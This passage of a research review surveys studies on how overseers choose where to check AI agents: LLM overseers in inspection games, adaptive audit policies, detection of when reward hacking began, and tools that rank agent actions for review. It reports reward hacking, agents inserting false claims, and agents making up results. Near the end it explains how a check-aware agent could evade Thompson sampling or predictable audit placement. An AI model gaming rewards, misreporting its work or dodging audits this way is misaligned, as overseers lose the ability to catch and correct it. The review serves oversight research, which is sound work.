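| GPT-4.1-mini, without reasoning | 5 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, without reasoning but fine-tuned | 5 | 82.6% |

All the models that hadn't been fine-tuned classified every round as harmless when given one round at a time. An overseer that relied on such a model would have a q of zero. After fine-tuning on 50 rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught every malicious round but also flagged about 18% of harmless ones. Musaffar and colleagues got the best results, about 78% accuracy, by waiting for three flags before accusing the assistant. If the flags were independent, that rule would still accuse 26% of assistants that stayed honest for ten rounds.

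These results are less certain than they look. The 10-round test had only 50 samples, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for a score of 81%. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the overseer could see the correct trivia answers, and seeing them would have made its task much easier. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the assistant wasn't trying to fool the overseer. The models read whatever they were given, so the study tests how well they judge evidence, not how well they choose where to look.

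In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) put the models on the inspected side of an inspection game. In each of 150 rounds, an employee chose to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. An algorithm played the employer and took into account how the employee would react. The employees were 67 people and four models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5), with about 50 or more runs of each model, tested between August and October 2025.

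People averaged 0.545 points per round and GPT-5 averaged 0.533, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 averaged only 0.371 and hardly ever worked. When told to predict the employer's move before choosing, it averaged 0.556, and the same instruction raised DeepSeek's score from 0.359 to 0.502. In a separate rock-paper-scissors test, GPT-5 outscored people against opponents at all three levels of sophistication.

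The study is relevant to the worst-case measure, though it doesn't show how well a language model would inspect. If models from 2025 can learn to anticipate an adaptive opponent, a tester can use a language model as the opponent and see how often it escapes the overseer. The language model might miss weaknesses that the exact calculation would find, so the calculation is better whenever the problem is small enough. An overseer model should leave its random choices to a random number generator, because the opponent could predict a pattern in the model's own choices.

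Searches of recent preprints found no study that scores how a language model chooses what to inspect against a Bayes-optimal policy for finding deceptive agents, though one may exist elsewhere. The monitors that Li and colleagues trained against deceptive agents read every transcript, so they don't choose which ones to inspect. The closest match in structure is *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), which compares people and language models with idealised Bayesian strategies in a version of the board game Battleship, where players have a limited number of questions and shots to find hidden ships. But the ships don't react to the search, and a player who hits one knows it immediately, whereas a monitor can read a deceptive transcript and still miss the deception.

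## What have tests of adaptive checking on AI agents found?

Several studies from 2026 test ways of choosing where to use a limited number of checks on AI agents, usually by comparing them with checks spread evenly or at random. Targeted checks mostly did better, sometimes by a wide margin. But no agent in these studies knew about the checks and tried to avoid them, and most of the studies looked for ordinary failures rather than deception.

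### Rerunning the tasks that fail

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, asked which tasks an evaluator should run and repeat when limited to a few trials. They recorded 824 trials of 70 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, playing both the agent and the customer. They then replayed the recordings in 30 shuffled orders, so that every policy for choosing tasks drew from the same outcomes.

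Each task has a fixed impact score of 5 if it involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and needs payment or confirmation, 3 if it makes any other change, and 1 if it is a lookup. The evaluator wants to maximize the total impact of the failures she finds.

The policy uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, which keeps a posterior for each task's failure rate. If all failure rates are equally likely at the start, the posterior is a Beta distribution with mean

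(1 + failures) / (2 + trials)

Before each trial, the policy draws a random failure rate for each task from that task's posterior, multiplies it by the task's impact score, and runs the task with the highest result. A task with impact 5 and one failure in three trials has a mean failure rate of 0.4, so it scores 2 on average. An untested task has a more spread-out posterior, so the policy sometimes draws a high rate for it and runs it. A lookup can never score above 1, so it rarely gets a trial while riskier tasks are failing.

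A second version also uses what the evaluator knows about a task before running it, such as whether it involves a payment. After every trial, a regression on all the results so far predicts each task's failure rate, and the policy counts that prediction as two extra trials. An untested task with a predicted rate of 80% starts with 1.6 extra failures and 0.4 extra successes, which raises its mean estimated failure rate from 50% to 65%. After a dozen real trials of the task, the two extra ones have little effect.

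The table gives each policy's score as a share of what an oracle would find. The oracle knows every recorded outcome in advance and picks the worst failures. The second and third policies choose at random one time in ten.

| Policy | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even allocation | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
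| Highest impact × observed failure rate | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with task information | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, or 6% of the recordings, the last policy found failures with 3.5 times the total impact of those found by even allocation. The paper's cost figures imply that it found about 44 failures with an average impact of 4.9, while even allocation found about 22 with an average of 2.9. The impact scores were available from the start, so only part of the gain came from learning which tasks fail. The study didn't include a fixed policy that ran the high-impact tasks. If those tasks failed about as often as the rest, such a policy would have reached about 43% of the oracle's total without using any trial results.

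Using the posterior helped little at 50 trials, where the simpler rule of multiplying impact by observed failure rate reached 82%. It helped more at 300 trials, because the simpler rule kept choosing at random a tenth of the time, while Thompson sampling explores less as its posteriors narrow. The task information made a clear difference only at 50 and 100 trials.

As the budget grows, the policy with task information loses its relative advantage over even allocation. It found 3.5 times as much impact at 50 trials, 2.4 times as much at 300 and 1.2 times as much at 700. With all 824 trials, every policy would find everything. The absolute gap first widens and then narrows, from 153 points of impact at 50 trials to 534 at 300 and 196 at 700.

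These scores count every repeat of a failure, so the policy gains points by rerunning tasks already known to fail. With about a dozen recordings per task, 50 failures could come from only five tasks. The repeats would be much less useful to an overseer looking for new kinds of deception. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't mean finding more varied ones, and warn that a task with few trials is unexamined and shouldn't be assumed safe.

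### Placing audits among agents that work together

When agents build on each other's work, an early error can spread. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BRA-Audit*, therefore place audits where the most unchecked work would flow onwards. They give each message an exposure:

exposure = rounds since the last audit of its author × number of messages it can affect, including itself

Each message's total is its own exposure plus that of all earlier messages that reach it without passing an audit. The cumulative unchecked exposure is the sum of these totals over all messages. The scheduler picks the audit that reduces this sum most, recalculates, and repeats until it has used up the budget.

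Suppose four agents each write a message based on the one before, and the third agent hasn't had an audit for five rounds.

| Message | Rounds since audit | Messages it can affect | Exposure | Unchecked exposure reaching it | Reduction if audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 0 |

The cumulative exposure is 4 + 7 + 17 + 18 = 46. An audit of message 3 stops 17 units from reaching message 4, so it comes first. After that, an audit of message 1 would remove 8 units and an audit of message 2 only 7, although message 2 scored higher than message 1 before the first audit. Blackwell's rule lets an overseer score agents separately, but she can't score these messages that way because each audit changes the value of the others.

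At each audit point, another language model reads everything since the previous audit. If it finds a problem, the system discards the affected work and redoes it. To test this, Wang, Lin and colleagues instructed 20% of the agents to insert false claims or misleading evidence. The next table gives the agent group's scores on 150 logic questions and on a task of proposing research ideas.

| Audits | Logic questions | Research ideas |
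|---|---|---|
| None, no false claims | 0.920 | 0.897 |
| None | 0.393 | 0.377 |
| 20%, placed by exposure | 0.760 | 0.757 |
| 40%, placed at random | 0.820 | 0.821 |
| 40%, placed by exposure | 0.860 | 0.902 |
| 60%, placed by exposure | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| 100% | 0.893 | 0.897 |

Most of the improvement came from auditing at all rather than from choosing carefully where to audit. With a 40% budget, random placement produced 91% of the improvement achieved with careful placement on the logic questions, and 85% on the research ideas. The remaining improvement on the logic questions amounts to six questions out of 150. The table has no results for random placement at 20% or 60%, so it doesn't show at which budget careful placement helps most.

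More audits also brought more false alarms. On runs without false claims, auditing everything wrongly flagged 12% of the logic runs and 16% of the research runs, compared with 4.7% and 6% at the 40% level. With fewer audits, errors spread further before an auditor caught them, so the agents had to redo more work.

The exposure formula leaves out what the audits found. An agent's priority falls after any audit, even one that caught it misbehaving, because the agent counts as recently checked. A Bayesian overseer who expected a caught agent to misbehave again would raise its priority. The formula also treats work that passes an audit as safe, which assumes that the auditor never misses anything.

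### Testing where the logs are thin

A company that replaces an agent has plenty of logs from the old version and few from the new one. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, use a few extra test runs to estimate how well the new agent will perform on average. They aim these runs at situations that the new agent will often meet but that the logs rarely cover. Their measure of poor coverage is

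sum over situations and actions of (new agent's share of time)² / (share of time in the combined data)

The sum is 1 if the data match the new agent's behaviour exactly, and it becomes very large if the new agent often does something that is rare in the data. For a given number of runs, an upper limit on the estimate's squared error is proportional to this sum.

Suppose a new driving agent will spend half its time in city traffic, but only 5% of 100 logged runs are in the city. With the logs alone, the measure is 5.26. Adding ten runs of the new agent would lower it to 3.03, while adding ten runs entirely in the city would lower it to 2.12. With more city runs, each one needs less extra weight in the estimate, which uses the same kind of weighting as the tax audits described earlier.

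An overseer can't always put an agent directly into the situation she wants to observe. For example, a car has to drive to a junction before she can see how it behaves there. The method is therefore limited to patterns of behaviour that are possible in the environment. It works in three rounds, and after each one it re-estimates how the environment responds and which situations still need data.

Li and colleagues tried this on a small grid maze, a lunar landing simulator and simulated driving with real traffic records from Waymo. In the driving test, the logs came from human drivers and the new agent was a trained driving policy. The table shows the estimate's typical error, multiplied by 100, with 1,000 logged runs. The error was about 3.8 without extra runs.

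| Extra runs | Human driving with some random actions | New agent itself | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 20 | 3.41 | 2.87 | 1.88 |
| 50 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 2.85 | 1.88 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |

Targeting helped most at 50 runs, where it halved the error compared with simply running the new agent. By 200 runs, the two methods were about equal. With only 500 logged runs and 100 extra ones, simply running the new agent did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error.

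Results differed in the other two tests, a maze and a landing simulator. In the maze, the correct value was about 3.0. With 100 logged runs, five targeted runs gave a typical error of 0.29, compared with 0.86 for five runs of the new agent. With 200 logged runs, both errors were below 0.1. In the landing simulator, targeting still gave a clearly lower error with 200 logged runs.

The method estimates average reward, which rare deception barely changes. If a deceptive act lowered the reward by one unit in one run out of 1,000, the average would fall by 0.001, about a tenth of the smallest error in the driving table. The method also requires the auditor to know how likely the new agent is to take each action in each situation. None of the agents tested was a language model.

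### Finding when reward hacking began

Reward hacking is when a model in training earns high scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created such flaws on purpose in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using another model to judge its answers, and added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six training runs.

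A detection agent then searched the training logs for the step where the hacking began. It saw the prompts, answers, scoring rules and total scores, but not the bonus. To grade the agent, the researchers determined the starting step from two measures, the gap between the scores with and without the bonus and the share of high-scoring answers that used the trick. The hacking counted as started once both measures had passed set thresholds. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds, which gave each run a range of starting steps and a most common one.

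Adaptive search has a large advantage in a problem like this. If the trick were easy to recognise and never disappeared once it had begun, each check would show whether to look earlier or later. Ten checks could then find the exact step where it began in a run of about 630 steps, while ten evenly spaced checks would leave gaps of about 57 steps. In practice, the trick may appear weakly at first, so one check isn't enough to tell which direction to search.

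| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 over six runs | 0 | 1.67 million |
| Claude Code, with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 over six runs | 0 | 2.04 million |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus | 274 over six runs | 0 | 1.28 million |
| Fixed monitor, with Qwen3.5-plus | 217 over three runs | 3 | 0.10 million |

The fixed monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It did much worse than the detection agent, but the agent used about 16 times as many tokens (the token counts cover four of the six runs), so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing steps adaptively rather than from reading more. Claude Code with the same underlying model is a fairer comparison, but it also chose its own steps.

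Wang, Hao and colleagues also limited how many investigative calls the agent could make, such as reading a training step or running an analysis. In the runs where the model learned to praise itself on general instructions or to add polite closing phrases to health answers, the agent with a very small budget named a step near the end of training, when the trick had become obvious. With larger budgets, its answer was close to the true start. The agent needed a larger budget for a run with a hidden preference for words like "empower", because the words appeared only weakly for a while.

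More calls did not help steadily in the other three runs:

- In a run where health answers began to end with "feel free", some medium budgets gave a start that was too early. The agent had trouble telling this trick from ordinary helpfulness and wordiness.
- In a run where the model learned a three-part format, the smallest budget usually produced no alarm. Larger budgets put the answer within the reference range, but often at a later step where the evidence was stronger.
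- In the health run with self-praise, accuracy improved overall but not with every increase.

How the agent uses its calls also matters. In an exploratory run with a different model, the agent mainly compared the first and last steps. It found real hacking but named step 631 as the start, when the correct answer was around step 116, because it hadn't looked at the steps in between.

All six runs contained reward hacking, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would report hacking in a run that had none. Two other training runs produced no hacking and would have made useful controls.

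### Choosing what to read within a long run

A reviewer of one long transcript has a similar problem, because she can't read every action closely. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that ranks actions for human review. It prioritises kinds of action that are much more common in one group of runs than in others, and varies its choices so that the reviewer doesn't keep seeing the same thing.

On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, the target misbehaviour made up 1.1% of actions. A reviewer reading at random would reach the first case at about the 91st action. With the tool's ordering, she would reach it at the fourth, after reading text equal to about 5% of an average transcript. With simplified versions of the tool, she would need to read between 62 and 149 actions. The version that ordered actions only for variety did worse than random order on two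 of the test sets, so an unusual action isn't necessarily suspicious.

The tool compares groups of agents, so it would lose its advantage if every group cheated in the same way and equally often.

The reader also has to recognise a problem when she sees it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people labelled the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs. Some runs had passed their final check even though the agent had made up a result or deleted the only copy of an experiment. Frontier models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs, and larger models did no better. A model with only 4 billion parameters did better after training on the labels. An overseer may therefore gain more by training her monitor than by improving the order in which it reads. The one-third figure isn't an estimate of q, though, because noticing that something is wrong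 is easier than finding exactly where it started.

### How the tests compare

| Study | What the checks looked for | Bayesian method | Main comparison | Where directing checks helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maji and Ghose Chowdhury | Failed tasks, weighted by impact | Yes | Even allocation and an oracle | At every budget tested, with the highest ratio at 6% of recordings |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | False claims from agents told to make them | No | Random placement | At 40%, the only level with this comparison |
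| Li and colleagues | Average performance of a new agent | No | Running the new agent itself | At 10 to 100 extra runs in driving, with little gain at 200 |
| Wang, Hao and colleagues | Start of reward hacking | No | Fixed monitor with a much smaller budget | Unclear, because the budgets differ |
| *Hodoscope* | Rare misbehaviour | No | Random order | In reaching the first case |

The false claims in the second study come closest to deception, but the agents were instructed to make them. The models in the reward-hacking study exploited their judge without trying to hide this from the detector. The cheating on ImpossibleBench might include deception, depending on what the agents reported about their work.

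Only three of the five methods are adaptive in the sense used here, where the results of earlier checks determine the next one. The other two are the audit scheduler, which responds to which agent was last audited and how messages flow, and the review tool, which sets its order without knowing the reviewer's verdicts.

An agent that did react to the checks could exploit some of these rules. Under basic Thompson sampling, an untested task with impact 5 scores 2.5 on average. By behaving well in the first five trials, the agent could lower that score to about 0.7, and the policy would then mostly test other tasks. An agent that knew the message graph and the audit records could work out where the next audits would fall and make its false claims elsewhere. The random inspections described in the earlier section on games would make both strategies riskier for the agent.

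Rare deception would also leave an adaptive rule with little to learn from. Over 40% of the airline trials failed under even allocation, so 50 trials gave the policy many failures to learn from. If only one trial in 1,000 were deceptive, 50 trials would probably reveal none. The policy could then choose tasks only by their impact scores and by avoiding those that had just passed, unless a monitor's scores provided some weaker evidence.

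### Why beating even checking is not enough

An adaptive policy's gain over checking evenly doesn't show how close it comes to the best possible policy. Suppose checking evenly finds 10 cases of deception and the adaptive policy finds 35 on the same budget. If the best possible policy would find 36, the adaptive policy is nearly optimal, but if the best would find 90, it misses most of what the overseer could have caught.

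The airline study is the only one of the five that gives an upper bound on the shortfall. No policy can beat the oracle's 250 points of impact from 50 trials. The adaptive policy found 215, which is at least 86% of the best possible score. The true figure is probably higher, because the oracle also has advance information about which trials will fail by chance. If the best tasks failed 90% of the time, an evaluator who knew this would expect to find only 225 points, and 215 is 96% of that.

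Full auditing doesn't provide a similar limit for the audit scheduler, because auditing 40% of the candidates on the research task scored slightly higher than auditing all of them. On a small message graph, a researcher could try every possible placement to find the one with the least unchecked exposure, but that placement might not catch the most false claims.

The targeted test runs have the same problem. Their plan minimises an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself, and relies on estimates of how the environment behaves. In the driving test with 500 logged runs, the plan did no better than simply running the new agent.

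A natural next test for the reward-hacking search would run a simple halving rule with the same model and number of calls as the detection agent. If the rule did as well as the agent, the agent's more elaborate investigation would be adding nothing.
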